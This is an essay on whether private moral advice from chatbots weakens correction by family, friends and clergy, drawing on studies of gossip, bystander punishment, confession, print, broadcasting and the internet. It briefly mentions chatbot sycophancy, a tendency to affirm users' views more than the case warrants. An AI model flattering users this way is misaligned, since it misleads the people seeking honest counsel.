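# Private Moral Advice from AI and Its Effect on Community Moral Correction

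## What is community moral correction, and how does private AI counsel differ from it?

Community moral correction occurs when family, friends, peers, clergy or neighbours lead a person to reconsider a moral view or an act. They may disagree to the person's face, rebuke them, gossip about them, or impose a sanction such as refusing to visit or share. Anthropologists have described these practices in small societies since the early twentieth century, and psychologists and economists have more recently studied them with diaries and laboratory games.

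Private AI counsel is moral or personal advice that a person gets from a chatbot in a conversation no one else in their life sees. Whether the advice is good or bad, a person can now ask a moral question and get a full answer without anyone in their community knowing they asked.

### One question, three advisers

Suppose a woman named Ruth has stopped speaking to her brother Tom. Their mother needed care for two years, and Ruth gave nearly all of it. Tom visited twice, and after the funeral he asked for his half of the house. Ruth blocked his number. Eight months later, she wonders whether that was right.

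Ruth might ask a friend who has known both her and Tom since school. The friend remembers that Tom was out of work in those years and ashamed of it. She may say so, and Ruth may resent it. Even if the friend keeps quiet, she now knows about the break. She will probably mention it to someone, and at Christmas she will ask whether Ruth has called.

Ruth's parish priest conducted the mother's funeral and met Tom there. His advice draws on a teaching about forgiveness that Ruth also professes, so she cannot easily dismiss it as his personal opinion. If she raises the matter in confession, he must not repeat it to anyone, but he can set her a penance and urge her to write to Tom, and he will see her on Sunday.

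Ruth could instead type the story into a chatbot at midnight. The reply may be considerate, and may well point out that Tom sees things differently. But it can take Tom's unemployment into account only if Ruth mentioned it. She can rephrase the question until she likes the answer, or close the window, and Tom, the friend and the priest won't know that she had doubts. Sycophancy is researchers' term for a chatbot's tendency to affirm the user's views, acts or self-image more than the case warrants. The strength of that tendency matters a good deal, but even a perfectly impartial chatbot would have heard only Ruth's account.

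### The steps of correction

When a community corrects someone, other people first learn of the act, and someone tells the person they disagree with it. The wronged party gets a hearing. The person's reputation comes to depend on how she responds, and someone later notices whether anything has changed. Few real cases include all of these steps, and the evidence is better for some steps than for others.

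People learn of others' wrongdoing largely through talk. In *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life*, Molho, Tybur and colleagues (2020) asked 257 Dutch adults each day for two weeks about behaviour they had found immoral, unacceptable or improper and how they had responded. In these daily reports, participants reported telling someone else in 44.1% of cases, confronting the offender in 35.4% and avoiding the offender in 34.8%. When they were present and could have spoken up, they confronted the offender nearly as often as they gossiped (42.6% against 45.9%).

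Participants were more likely to confront offenders they valued, and more likely to gossip about or avoid those they valued less. They also confronted less and gossiped more when the act seemed more serious, which Molho and colleagues interpret as caution about retaliation. These findings rely on self-reports, and participants may have overstated how often they spoke up. Still, the pattern suggests that Ruth's close friend is one of the few people who would tell her directly that she was wrong, while acquaintances would be more likely to talk about it among themselves.

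That division of labour probably varies between countries. According to *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies*, people in countries with higher median incomes tend to see gossip as a more appropriate response to a violation and physical confrontation as less appropriate. Gossip that never reaches its target can correct her only if others treat her differently, and she may not work out why they do.

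In a camp of twenty to forty people, criticism usually reaches the person criticised. Wiessner (2005), in *Norm Enforcement among the Ju/'hoansi Bushmen*, analysed 308 conversations she noted down in 1974 and 1996–97 among the Ju/'hoansi, a people of Botswana and Namibia who lived mainly by hunting and gathering in the 1970s. Of these conversations, 56% contained criticism of somebody and 7% contained praise. In 69% of the critical conversations the offender was present or within earshot, and in another 21% close relatives were there who would clearly pass the criticism on.

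However, people treated quarrels between relatives differently. Most criticism, such as that of boasting, drunkenness or stirring up trouble, came from groups of three or more people, but a lone individual made 31 of the 43 complaints about neglected duties to kin. The Ju/'hoansi told Wiessner that they hesitate to take sides because they "do not know their hearts", meaning they cannot tell why a relative failed to help. So even where people criticise one another aloud every day, a break like Ruth's would draw less comment from outsiders than showing off would.

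In this literature, the wronged party gets the fullest hearing among the Enga, a farming people in the highlands of Papua New Guinea. Wiessner's *The role of third parties in norm enforcement in customary courts* draws on 333 village court cases from a study that ran from 2008 to 2019. About 40% of them concerned marriage, and the rest were mostly about property, land and assault. The magistrates are usually respected local men, and between 30 and more than 200 people come to listen. A case takes one to three hours because all sides speak and members of the public give their opinions. The main aim is to compensate the victim and bring the wrongdoer back into good standing, and relatives and neighbours often help to pay. Wiessner argues that hearing everyone lowers the risk of acting on false or incomplete information. A friend or an AI program that hears only one party lacks this safeguard.

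The weakest part of community correction seems to be checking afterwards whether the offender has changed. Enga magistrates do not follow up on a settlement except in the rare case when someone complains that it has not been honoured. The Ju/'hoansi lived so close together that they could hardly avoid noticing whether an offender carried on. They often began with mockery and criticized him more harshly over the following days if he did not stop. After they teased and then scolded one man for acting like a big shot, he slaughtered one of his few cows and shared the meat. Another man left camp for some weeks after people refused to share meat with him.

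Most criticism had less dramatic results. In 39% of cases the target heard the message but made no visible response, and Wiessner estimates that only about a third of those complaints led to any change. In another 13% of cases the target took or considered corrective action. A fair comparison with chatbots therefore has to account for the wrongs that communities leave uncriticized and the criticism that changes nothing.

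### Why people seldom correct themselves

Ruth could also think the matter over alone, but Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, gave reasons to expect little from that. His social intuitionist model is a theory of how people make moral judgments. It starts from moral intuition, a sudden feeling that something is good or bad, without any awareness of having weighed evidence.

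The model has six links between intuition, judgment and reasoning, four of which form its core:

1. In *intuitive judgment*, an event triggers an intuition and a verdict follows at once.
2. In *post hoc reasoning*, the person looks for arguments to support the verdict she has already reached.
3. In *reasoned persuasion*, she puts those arguments to someone else, and they work, when they work, by triggering a new intuition in the listener.
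4. In *social persuasion*, the mere fact that friends or allies have judged the matter shifts her own judgment, with no argument at all.

The remaining two links occur within one person's mind, and Haidt expected both to be less common. In *reasoned judgment*, a person reasons their way to a conclusion that goes against their first intuition, which he thought happens mainly when that intuition is weak. In *private reflection*, a person considers the situation from another side, typically by imagining themselves in someone else's place, until a competing intuition arises.

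Part of the support comes from cases where the reasons people give plainly do not produce their verdicts. Haidt and two colleagues asked Americans and Brazilians about offensive but harmless acts, such as eating one's own dead dog. Most participants agreed that nobody was hurt but usually still called the act wrong. How much it would have bothered them to watch the act predicted their judgments better than any harm they claimed to see. Wheatley and Haidt gave people a hypnotic suggestion to feel a pang of disgust at an ordinary word, either "take" or "often". Those people then condemned characters in short stories more severely when the story contained their word.

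Research on biased reasoning supports this. People asked to defend a view look for evidence on their own side and tend to stop once they have found some. When students with firm opinions on the death penalty were shown research pointing both ways, they accepted the findings they liked and criticized the others. Ruth, awake at night, is therefore more likely to count Tom's two visits again than to ask why there were only two. Haidt hypothesizes that people rarely overturn an intuition by private reasoning because they rarely use reasoning to question their own attitudes.

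Other people do not automatically supply what is missing. Haidt gives the example of a friend who complains that a man named Robert mistreated her. The listener tends to agree, because people agree with those they like, and does not consider what good reasons Robert might have had. The listener has cause to think harder only if Robert is also a friend. The two may then argue, and each may get the other to see Robert's conduct differently. By this account, a friend is not much of a check on Ruth unless that friend also likes Tom. Argument may also leave two people further apart when they begin with strong and opposite intuitions.

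Haidt presented this as a plausible alternative to the theories of his day, and said that much of the evidence for the links came from outside moral judgment. He was describing how people judge and did not claim that they ought to judge this way. He also accepted that some people change their minds by thinking things over. He advised anyone who wants to judge better to seek out people respected for wisdom and open-mindedness and discuss the evidence with them.

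This scheme predates current chatbots, and it is not obvious where they fit into it. A chatbot's reply can contain arguments and vivid redescriptions, so it could work through reasoned persuasion. It could also aid private reflection. For example, Ruth might ask for the letter that Tom would write, and feel something on reading it that she had not felt before. Social persuasion is harder to reproduce, because the pressure comes from people whose company Ruth wants to keep, and she loses nobody's company by ignoring a chatbot. Some users may come to treat a chatbot as a friend, though, and for them the pressure might be partly real.

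### What bystanders are willing to do

Communities influence their members not only through argument but also because people with no part in a quarrel will step in. Haidt treats this as a dividing line between humans and chimpanzees, among whom generally only the injured animal retaliates.

In experiments published in 2004, the economists Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher measured how willing bystanders are to punish unfairness at their own expense. One student held 100 points, worth real money, and could give up to 50 to a second student who had none. A third student, the observer, had 50 points and was unaffected by the transfer, but could spend points to fine the first student, who lost three points for each one spent. At each transfer level below an equal split, about 60% of the 22 observers paid for a fine, which a purely selfish observer would never do. When the first student gave nothing,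 observers spent 14 points on average, which cost the first student 42. The first student lost about 8.4 points for every 10 by which the transfer fell short of an equal split, so giving less was still slightly profitable.

In a second experiment, an observer could fine either of two players, each of whom could keep 10 points or give them to the other. The experimenter tripled any points given. Of 24 observers, 45.8% fined a player who kept the points when the partner gave theirs away. When both players kept their points, 20.8% imposed a fine, and the fines were much smaller. The observers judged the same act differently depending on what the other player had done, which they could do only because they saw both moves. An adviser who hears one side has to rely on that person's account of what the other did.

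Bystanders do seem to punish wrongdoing, but only modestly. Fehr and Fischbacher also found that victims punish harder than bystanders do. In an experiment with 92 more students, recipients spent about 4.5 points on fines for every 10 points by which the transfer fell short of an equal split, while outsiders spent about 2.1. The recipients' fines were large enough to make an equal split the most profitable choice, but under the outsiders' fines it was more profitable to give only 10 points. The students set their fines in advance for each possible transfer, which may not be how people respond to a wrong they have just witnessed. In the Dutch diaries, direct confrontation was considerably rarer when strangers had wronged other strangers, the everyday situation closest to this game.

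Bystanders have a much larger effect when they can talk. Feinberg, Willer and Schultz (2014), in *Gossip and Ostracism Promote Cooperation in Groups*, had 216 people play for small sums in groups of four, changing groups every round so that no two players met twice in the same game. Each player received 10 points a round and chose how many to put into a common fund, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally among the four. Each point contributed therefore returned half a point to every member, including the giver. The group earned the most if everyone contributed everything, but each player earned more by keeping points back.

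All participants played three versions of the game, with six rounds in each. In the basic version, they learned only what the others had given. In the gossip version, they could also send a note about one groupmate to that person's next group. In the last version, the new group could read such notes and then vote to exclude one member from the round.

| Version of the game | Average given over six rounds (out of 60) | Trend over the rounds |
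|---|---|---|
| Basic | 17.54 | Falling |
| Gossip | 29.79 | Falling |
| Gossip and exclusion | 42.89 | Rising |

In the gossip version, players used about 85% of their chances to gossip and wrote mostly about those who had given less than the rest. Part of the effect appeared in the first round, before anyone had gossiped or voted, when players gave 6.80 points if exclusion was possible and 4.91 in the basic version. The rest came from exclusion itself. Excluded players gave 2.86 points more on average in the round after their return than in the round before their exclusion, while the others gave 0.26 more over the same period. Exclusion reduced earnings at first because smaller groups earned less, but by the sixth round the groups that could exclude players were earning the most.

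The decline in giving under gossip alone is relevant to Ruth's case. Gossip raised giving but did not sustain it; groups sustained it once they could also act on the gossip. Both sets of experiments measured only what strangers did with points in under two hours, not whether anyone's moral views had changed. A player who gives more after being excluded may have had a change of heart, or may simply have learned that giving too little leads to exclusion. Haidt recognises the same ambiguity in social persuasion, which sometimes produces only outward conformity but often shapes what people privately think.

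### Four advisers compared

Besides Ruth's three advisers, the table includes an online crowd, meaning strangers on a forum where people post their conflicts and ask for a verdict. The entries describe typical cases, and exceptions to each are easy to find.

| Adviser | Knows the other side? | Remembers? | Has a stake? | Shares the person's norms? | Can sanction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | Often, if a friend of both | Yes | Yes, in the friendship | Mostly | Yes: coolness, gossip, withdrawal |
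| Clergy | Sometimes, in a small congregation | Yes, though sometimes under a duty of secrecy | Yes, in the peace of the congregation | Yes, through a common creed | Yes: penance, or loss of a role or rite |
| Online crowd | No, only the post | Hardly, though the thread may stay public | Very little | It varies | Scorn, usually from strangers |
| Chatbot | Only what the user types | Within a conversation; across conversations if the product has a memory and the user leaves it on | None in the relationship | Default values, unless the user asks for others | No, beyond declining to help |

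Default values are the moral considerations and verdicts that a model gives when the user has not asked for a particular outlook. A church's teaching plays a similar role for a priest. But Ruth chose her church, or grew up in it, and knows roughly what it teaches, while few users could say what a chatbot's defaults are.

Like the chatbot, the online crowd hears only one side, which is the chatbot's main weakness. But the crowd answers in public, its members disagree with one another in front of the person asking, and Tom might come across the thread. A talk with a friend is also private, and a friend who never passes anything on or brings the matter up again offers little more correction than a chatbot would. The difference between people and chatbots is therefore partly one of degree. The memory, stake and sanctions that let a community correct its members also let it do harm when its norms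 are bad.

The effect on moral correction depends greatly on whether Ruth asks the chatbot instead of her friend or before seeing her. Displacement means consulting AI instead of people. If she sees her friend afterwards, every step of correction is still possible, and she may arrive with a well-rehearsed defence or a half-written letter to Tom.

### Drift, convergence and two kinds of spread

If many people took such questions to chatbots instead of to one another, two opposite results seem possible. One is drift, in which people's moral views move away from one another's, or from their community's, because nothing pulls them back. Ruth would drift if her view of what she owes a brother hardened in a direction that her friends and her parish would have resisted. The other is convergence, which some researchers call homogenization, in which people's moral views become more alike. This would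 happen if Ruth and a million others absorbed the same view from the same few systems.

Convergence is defined as a change in how much people differ, whatever the cause, while the definition of drift includes a specific cause, the absence of correction. Showing that people's views have moved apart would therefore not be enough to establish drift, because migration or a political quarrel could also move them apart.

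Within-community spread is how much the members of one community differ from each other, and between-community spread is how much the averages of different communities differ. For example, three villagers and three city-dwellers might rate, from 0 to 10, how acceptable it is to cut off a sibling. The villagers answer 2, 3 and 4, and the city-dwellers answer 6, 7 and 8. Variance measures spread as the average squared distance from the mean. Within each community it is about 0.67. The community averages are 3 and 7, and their variance around the overall mean of 5 is 4. When communities are the same size, the total variance is the average within-community variance plus the between-community variance. The total here is about 4.67, and most of it comes from the difference between village and city.

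Depolarization is narrower than convergence. It occurs when the gap shrinks between people who at first leaned in opposite directions, and it can occur on one question while they still differ about much else. Moral pluralism is the coexistence of different moral outlooks, which some people value in itself and others value as a way to find errors. Value lock-in is the extreme form of convergence, in which one set of values dominates and neither argument nor experience can change that.

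Moral views can grow more varied within communities while the differences between communities shrink. Researchers who track only the total variation could then see little change and miss both the drift and the convergence.

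## Did print, broadcasting and the internet weaken community moral authority?

Fears of drift and convergence are older than chatbots. Print, broadcasting and the internet each gave people moral guidance that their neighbours had not chosen. The fears rest on the claims that private access to advice weakens local correction and that shared sources make people's views more alike. The effects of these earlier media partly test both claims.

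The evidence varies in quality. In the best studies, chance determined which of several similar places received a medium, as when a mountain blocked a transmitter's signal to a village, so later differences between those places are probably due to the medium. Other studies compare heavy users with light users, who may have differed from the start. The evidence for the Middle Ages is little more than records of what the Church required and the books that survive.

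### Private confession

In the early centuries of Christianity, people guilty of grave sins did penance in front of the congregation. Private confession to a priest, with a set penance for each sin, gradually replaced this practice and was well established by the ninth century. In 1215 the Fourth Lateran Council required the faithful to confess all their sins at least once a year. If privacy alone weakened community correction, the effect should have appeared after 1215, because ordinary Christians now had to discuss their wrongdoing with an adviser who could not repeat it.

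However, the Council told people to confess to their own priest, who lived among the people they had wronged. In *The Social History of Confession in the Age of the Reformation*, Bossy (1975) set out to test the hypothesis that before the Reformation ordinary villagers had experienced confession mainly as a way of settling offences that would otherwise disturb the peace of the community. Some of the texts he cites fit this well. A church council at Reims in 1583 told priests to refuse absolution to anyone who had not made peace with a neighbour they hated, or at least resolved to. In an Italian story from about 1515, a young peasant confesses to a string of thefts, including some of the priest's own corn, and then, with much more embarrassment, to a sin that harmed nobody else. The priest dismisses the second sin and tells him to stop stealing and return the corn.

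In the Middle Ages, Ruth would therefore have received private advice, but her priest might well have told her to settle with Tom before he could absolve her.

Bossy suspected that the Catholic reforms of the sixteenth century shifted the emphasis from relations between neighbours to the inner discipline of the individual. The physical setting of confession also changed, though slowly. In the 1570s Carlo Borromeo, the archbishop of Milan, called for a screen between priest and penitent, with holes about the size of a pea. Inspectors who visited 141 country parishes around Bergamo in 1575 ordered 55 to build a confessional and noted that another 11 had none.

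Bossy admitted that his hypothesis might be wrong, and more private confession did not necessarily mean a weaker Church. Many scholars have treated confession in early modern Spain as an instrument of social control, a view O'Banion examines in *The Sacrament of Penance and Religious Life in Golden Age Spain*. A priest who hears everyone's secrets can correct faults that gossip would never reveal. In Bossy's account, the neighbours' role in moral correction may have weakened instead.

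Some fifteenth-century households bypassed the parish priest by asking the pope's office for a personal confessor. Sean Sapp, a historian at the University of Notre Dame, draws on a count of 13,662 surviving requests. Most covered a married couple, so at least twice as many people were involved. The arrangement was popular with merchants and lesser nobles because the confessor could travel with them. Such a confessor presumably had less reason than a parish priest to take up a neighbour's grievance.

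Priests in different countries worked from the same books. The historian Thomas Tentler found that three manuals on confession were among the first international bestsellers in print. Confession guided by such manuals is probably the closest historical parallel to private AI counsel, since the conversation was secret and the guidance behind it was standardized. The parallel is imperfect, because a villager heard the advice from a priest who knew the village and could adapt it. Surviving copies show how widely the manuals circulated, but not whether priests followed them or whether penitents' views became more alike.

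### The printing press and the Reformation

The historian Elizabeth Eisenstein argued in 1979 that print made identical texts available to readers in distant cities, but also let them attach themselves to movements that had no supporters where they lived. In a passage that the economist Jared Rubin quotes, she wrote of "silent adherence to causes" whose advocates could not be found in any one parish. She thought local solidarity had declined as a result.

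Rubin (2012), in *Printing and Protestants*, tested part of this argument by asking whether European cities that had a press by 1500 were more likely to become Protestant. A simple comparison could overstate the effect of the press, because literate cities might have welcomed both printers and reformers. It could also understate the effect, because the Catholic Church was one of the printers' largest customers, so presses also clustered in bishops' cities, which tended to stay Catholic.

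To get around this, Rubin used each city's distance from Mainz, where Johann Gutenberg had invented the European press around 1450. The first printers were Gutenberg's apprentices and partners, and they kept the alloys for casting metal type secret, so printing spread outward from Mainz roughly in circles. If distance from Mainz affected a city's religion only by making a press more or less likely, Rubin could use it to isolate the effect of the press. He also accounted for population, universities, bishops, political independence, and distance from Wittenberg and Zürich, where the reformers Martin Luther and Huldrych Zwingli were based.

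| Year | Extra chance of being Protestant for a city with a press: estimate with controls only | Estimate using distance from Mainz |
|---|---|---|
| 1530 | No clear effect | 52.1 percentage points |
| 1560 | 9.4 points | 43.6 points |
| 1600 | 11.0 points | 28.7 points |

Rubin attributes the large gap between the two columns to the Church's early use of print, which would hide the effect in the simpler estimates. That is plausible, but it means the larger estimates depend heavily on the assumption about Mainz. An alternative statistical method gave weaker results, with a negative and statistically insignificant estimate for 1600. In the published article, Rubin (2014) put the effect by 1600 at 29 points or more. The evidence that presses helped the first wave of conversions looks stronger than the evidence for a lasting effect.

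Even the largest estimate is weak evidence on whether private reading freed individuals from their neighbours' authority, because Rubin's data record the religion of whole cities. Most people could not read, and the pamphlets, usually about eight pages long, were written to be read aloud in public. Reformers who already held Church posts preached the new doctrines from the pulpit, and in many cities the council brought the preachers in, so print may have helped one communal authority replace another.

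The number of printers also seems to have mattered. *Media, Markets and Institutional Change* (2015), a Naked Capitalism column by researchers who studied more than 190 cities and towns, reports that places with more competing printing firms produced more Protestant works. This held even after the researchers accounted for the amount and type of material each city had printed before the Reformation. The finding is a correlation, but it suggests that a medium's effect on the variety of views depends partly on how many people can decide what it carries.

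### Stricter discipline in Geneva, and anonymous advice in London

Protestants dropped the duty to confess to a priest (de Boer 1995, *Confession, Reform, and Social Practice in Counter-Reformation Lombardy*), while the Catholic Church reaffirmed it. If print and private faith loosened communal correction, we might expect Protestant cities to have been the most permissive.

Geneva was an exception. The city adopted the Reformation in 1536 and became a major centre of Protestant publishing, and its ministers wanted ordinary people to know the Bible. In 1541 it also created the Consistory, a body of pastors and lay elders that met weekly. The elders had to watch over everyone's conduct, admonish wrongdoers and bring the more serious cases before the whole body. The Consistory questioned people about quarrels, missed sermons, drunkenness and sexual misconduct. It tried to reconcile spouses and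 neighbours, and it could bar an unrepentant person from communion.

Geneva shows that a community whose members read for themselves can build new ways to correct them. We can't conclude from one city that reading made discipline stricter, especially since much else changed there in those years, including the arrival of thousands of refugees. The same leaders promoted the books and ran the discipline, and people usually discussed their reading in households and at sermons, where others were present.

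The *Athenian Mercury*, which the bookseller John Dunton launched in London in 1691, was closer to private counsel. Readers sent in anonymous questions about courtship, marriage, religion and science, and a small group of writers posing as a learned society printed answers. People could now ask moral questions of strangers who, like a chatbot, had only the asker's account.

Their answers were public, though, unlike a chatbot's. Neighbours could read the advice, laugh at it or disagree with it, even if they did not know who had asked. People who post their conflicts on Reddit for strangers to judge are doing something similar. The paper closed in 1697, and there seems to be no way to measure whether it changed how Londoners treated one another.

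### Television, radio and village life

The best evidence that a medium weakened the settings where moral correction takes place comes from Indonesia. Olken (2009), in *Do Television and Radio Destroy Social Capital?*, used data from more than 600 villages in East and Central Java in 2003–04. These villages had a lot of social capital, meaning the groups, contacts and trust that connect people. The average village had 179 groups, or about one for every 15 adults, including savings clubs, neighbourhood associations and Koran study circles.

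Mountains blocked television signals to some villages and not others. After Olken set aside two outlying subdistricts, reception had little relation to what the villages had been like in 1990, before private television reached them. He could then compare villages in the same district that received different numbers of channels. For each extra channel, he found that:

- adults spent about 14 more minutes a day on television and radio, on top of an average of three hours;
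- villages had about 7% fewer social groups;
- attendance at group meetings was about 11% lower per adult, according to hamlet leaders, though the drop in villagers' own reports was smaller and not statistically significant;
- the share of people who said they would trust others fell by about 4 percentage points, or 16% of the average.

Villagers did not seem to make up for this by seeing friends informally, and if anything they visited one another less. In a second comparison, covering rural Indonesia as a whole before and after private channels arrived, each new channel also lowered the chance that a person took part in any social organization, by 2.4 percentage points.

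These results support the claim that media can loosen local ties, but they are less clear about moral correction. The decline occurred mainly in non-religious groups. Religious groups, where people might be most likely to discuss right and wrong, showed no clear fall in number or attendance. Trust in people from the village as a whole fell by 5.3 points, but trust in people from the same neighbourhood fell by only 1.2, which could be due to chance. Villagers' ties to the people best placed to correct them may therefore have been the least affected.

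Olken also observed one form of correction directly. All the villages were building a road with public money, and the builders had to account for their spending at open meetings. Fewer people came where reception was better, but just as many spoke. The meetings were no less likely to discuss corruption or act on it, and Olken found no more theft. Perhaps the villagers who stayed at home were mostly those who would have only listened. A community can apparently lose some participation and still hold people to account, at least over money and when a formal meeting is already in place.

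Olken could not separate the effects of television from those of radio, or the effect of time spent on them from the effect of the programmes' content. Content matters for the claim that shared sources make views more alike, and a study from India tested that claim more directly. In *The Power of TV*, Jensen and Oster (2007) followed women in 180 communities between 2001 and 2003, when 21 villages got cable television for the first time. The most popular programmes showed city families in which women were better educated, had fewer children and often worked outside the home.

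Jensen and Oster found that after cable television arrived in a village, women were less likely to say that a husband may beat his wife in certain situations, less likely to want their next child to be a boy, and more likely to report making decisions for themselves. Within two years, 45% to 70% of the difference between rural and urban women had disappeared, depending on the measure. The study compared changes in the same women over time, which removes fixed differences between villages, and found that earlier changes in attitudes did not predict which villages would get cable next. The effects were largest where attitudes had been furthest from those on screen. These results suggest that television changed how much weight women gave to the behaviour of the people around them.

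This looks like convergence between village and city. In the published article, Jensen and Oster (2009) also reported falls in the acceptance of violence and in the preference for sons. But a reanalysis by Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2018), *All You Need is Cable TV?*, weakened some of these conclusions. They reproduced most of the results with the original data and code, but found that the article had misdescribed one of the six questions about violence, which actually asked about a wife who misused household money or spent it on herself. Without that question, the effect on attitudes to violence was smaller and only marginally significant. When they counted only women who rejected beating in every situation, cable had no effect. The results on women's autonomy were more robust, although they also depended partly on how autonomy is defined.

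Iversen and Palmer-Jones also found no effect among women with no education, who made up 53.8% of the sample. If schooled women moved towards urban attitudes while their unschooled neighbours did not, attitudes would have converged between communities but may have diverged within them. Neither study measured this directly, and the outcome would depend on where the two groups of women began.

### Religious affiliation and the internet

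Print and broadcasting offered everyone in an area much the same material. The internet let people choose among millions of sources and find others like themselves.

Downey (2014), in *Religious affiliation, education and Internet use*, asked whether internet use drew people away from religion, using answers from 8,951 American adults in the General Social Survey between 2000 and 2010. People who spent more time online were less likely to have a religious affiliation, even after he accounted for upbringing, income, education and year of birth. In one worked example, a college graduate born in 1970 and raised in a religion had an 88% chance of being affiliated if they rarely used the internet, and an 81% chance if they used it for seven hours or more a week. Downey estimated that internet use could account for about 5.1 million of the 25 million additional Americans without a religion since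 the 1980s, or about 20% of the change. The range of uncertainty was wide, from 1.8 to 7.2 million.

Downey acknowledges that this correlation does not prove causation. He argues that leaving religion is unlikely to make people use the internet more, and that any hidden cause would have to be something new that also spread during the 1990s and 2000s. But a hidden cause need not be new to explain why heavy users differed from light users in the same years. People who were curious about other ways of life, or already loosely tied to their congregation, may have been quicker both to go online and to leave. The 20% figure is therefore what the internet would explain if the whole association were causal.

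Downey suggests that the internet introduced people in homogeneous communities to other beliefs and allowed doubters to find one another. If internet use did lead people to leave their congregations, it also separated them from people who might have noticed and commented on their conduct. But the survey questions he used did not cover who had taken over that role, or whether people's moral views had changed along with their affiliation.

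### Global village or scattered tribes?

Before most households were online, Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson (1997), in *Electronic Communities*, worked out when easier communication would unite people and when it would divide them. They give each person a profile that lists how much the person knows about each topic. They measure the similarity between two people as the cosine of the angle between their profiles, which is 1 if they know the same things in the same proportions and 0 if they have no topics in common.

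If people could talk to everyone, all their profiles would become the same, creating a global village. But people have limited time and attention, so each can keep up with only a few others. In one example, twelve people of three types begin in mixed local groups, with an average similarity of 0.77. When they gain access to everyone and choose only people of their own type, average similarity drops to 0.27. Of the 66 pairs, the 18 of the same type are now identical, and the other 48 have nothing in common.

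The same change can produce both drift and convergence. Neighbours who used to learn from one another become strangers, while people who share an interest come to know the same things wherever they live. Whether variety seems to rise or fall depends on whether "community" means a village or an online group. Rosenblat and Mobius use a different model in *Getting Closer or Drifting Apart?* and reach a related result, that individuals grow closer while groups grow further apart.

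Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson deduced these results from assumptions, and they did not claim that fragmentation was inevitable. If people prefer variety, they become more integrated with the same access. *Global village or cyber-Balkans?*, the article they eventually published in 2005, also treats the technology as able to bridge gaps or divide groups. The model also concerns what people know and whom they talk to, but people can know the same things and still disagree about what is right.

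### Did the internet polarize people?

Hostility between American political parties rose as the internet spread, as the fear of fragmentation would predict, but polarization grew more among older people, who used social media less. *Is the Internet Causing Political Polarization?* (Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2017) combined nine measures of polarization, such as dislike of the other party and voting for a single party across different offices, into one index. Between 1996 and 2012, the index rose by 0.38 points among people aged 75 and over and by 0.05 among those under 40. In 2012, about 80% of the younger group used social media, compared with less than 20% of the older group.

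Brown University's *Web use does not account for the rapid growth in political polarization* (2017) describes the published version, which extends the data to 2016 and shows the same pattern on all but one of eight measures. Feelings about the two parties polarized three times as fast among people aged 65 and over as among those aged 18 to 39.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that the internet was the main cause of the overall rise, but they do not rule out a smaller effect. Young people who became more partisan online might have influenced their parents, or pushed politicians and television channels to extremes that older people then followed. In a brief for the Cato Institute, the three economists replied that such indirect effects would have to be quite large for the internet to be the main cause.

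Evidence from studies designed to identify causes is less favourable to the internet. According to *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media*, most such studies found that digital media increased polarization, and in established democracies this held for both social media and general internet use. In experiments, exposure to opposing views increased polarization on Twitter, but opposing news on Facebook made people less hostile to the other side. The internet may therefore have made its users somewhat more polarized, even though other causes drove most of the national trend. Party hostility is only a rough measure of moral disagreement, because people can come to despise the other party without changing their minds about what is right.

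### Four decades of world values

National differences in values grew between 1981 and 2022, even as satellite television and the internet spread. If shared media steadily made people alike, these differences should have shrunk. The World Values Survey has interviewed representative samples across the world since 1981, and 76 countries have taken part more than once. National averages moved further apart on 27 of the 40 value questions asked in all seven rounds. The standard deviation of these averages rose by 141% for whether homosexuality can be justified and by 42% for whether children should learn obedience.

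The share of Australians who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39% in the country's first survey to 18% in the latest. In Pakistan, the share rose from 32% to 49%.

Three details complicate the picture:

- The divergence slowed in the later rounds.
- Countries that are close to one another increasingly held similar values, so there was convergence within regions alongside divergence between them.
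- Disagreement within countries showed no general trend, rising in some and falling in others.

A shift in the same direction everywhere would not show whether communities had lost moral authority, because societies can all become more permissive and still differ as much as before. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, which covers 25,422 people in 90 societies, reports that norms have generally loosened but still differ between societies.

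This evidence doesn't isolate the effect of media, because wealth, migration, religion and politics changed at the same time. But it counts against the idea that a more connected world must hold more uniform values. One likely reason connection didn't make values uniform is that audiences in different places watched fewer of the same programmes than the technology allowed. Many people prefer programmes from their own country or region, and some governments restrict foreign ones.

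### A medium that answers back

The Indonesian findings apply only partly to chatbots. Heavy chatbot use could keep people away from their neighbours, as any medium that fills their evenings can. But Ruth may spend only ten minutes asking a chatbot about Tom. If that weakens correction, the more likely reason is that she no longer feels a need to raise the matter with her friend. None of the broadcasting studies measured this effect, because viewers cannot ask a television for advice.

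The Indian study suggests that an outlook from outside the community can change some people's attitudes within months, without anyone arguing for it. A chatbot's default values could spread in a similar way. However, a village woman who watched a serial had to work out what it meant for her own marriage, alone or with the relatives watching with her. A chatbot can apply its values to a user's own situation and answer her objections. Before chatbots, this kind of advice came mainly from people, such as confessors, friends and advice columnists. Evidence about one-way media may therefore understate how much a chatbot can influence someone. It may also overstate how similar the effects will be across users, because two people who describe their lives differently can receive different advice.

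In Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson's model, people become divided because they have time for only a few contacts and pick those who resemble them. But many people with opposite tastes can now consult the same chatbot. If it gives them all the same guidance, they may move closer together, as everyone does in the model when there is no limit on contacts. If it adapts to each user's outlook, the sorting that once took place between websites could take place inside a single product, and the number of people using it would be a poor measure of how alike their views were becoming.

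Earlier media also left material that other people could examine. Villagers could argue about a pamphlet read aloud, and Londoners could mock an answer in the *Athenian Mercury*. When Geneva's pastors and elders built a new system of discipline, they knew which doctrines and books they were responding to. A private chatbot conversation gives a family or congregation no comparable material to dispute.

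## Who takes moral questions to AI, and do they then consult people less?

A community loses little moral correction to private AI advice if only a few members seek it, or if those who do still consult people as well. Pollsters have reasonable figures on how many people seek such advice. It is harder to say whether those people then consult others less, because researchers have mostly measured how people feel about human and AI advisers, and seldom whom they consult.

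### How many people ask

The percentages in news reports are easy to misread because each poll counts a different group. The most detailed American figures come from Elon University, which worked with *The Washington Post*. According to *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’*, the polling firm YouGov interviewed 4,268 adult internet users in May 2026. The university classed 27% of adult internet users as "AI companion users".

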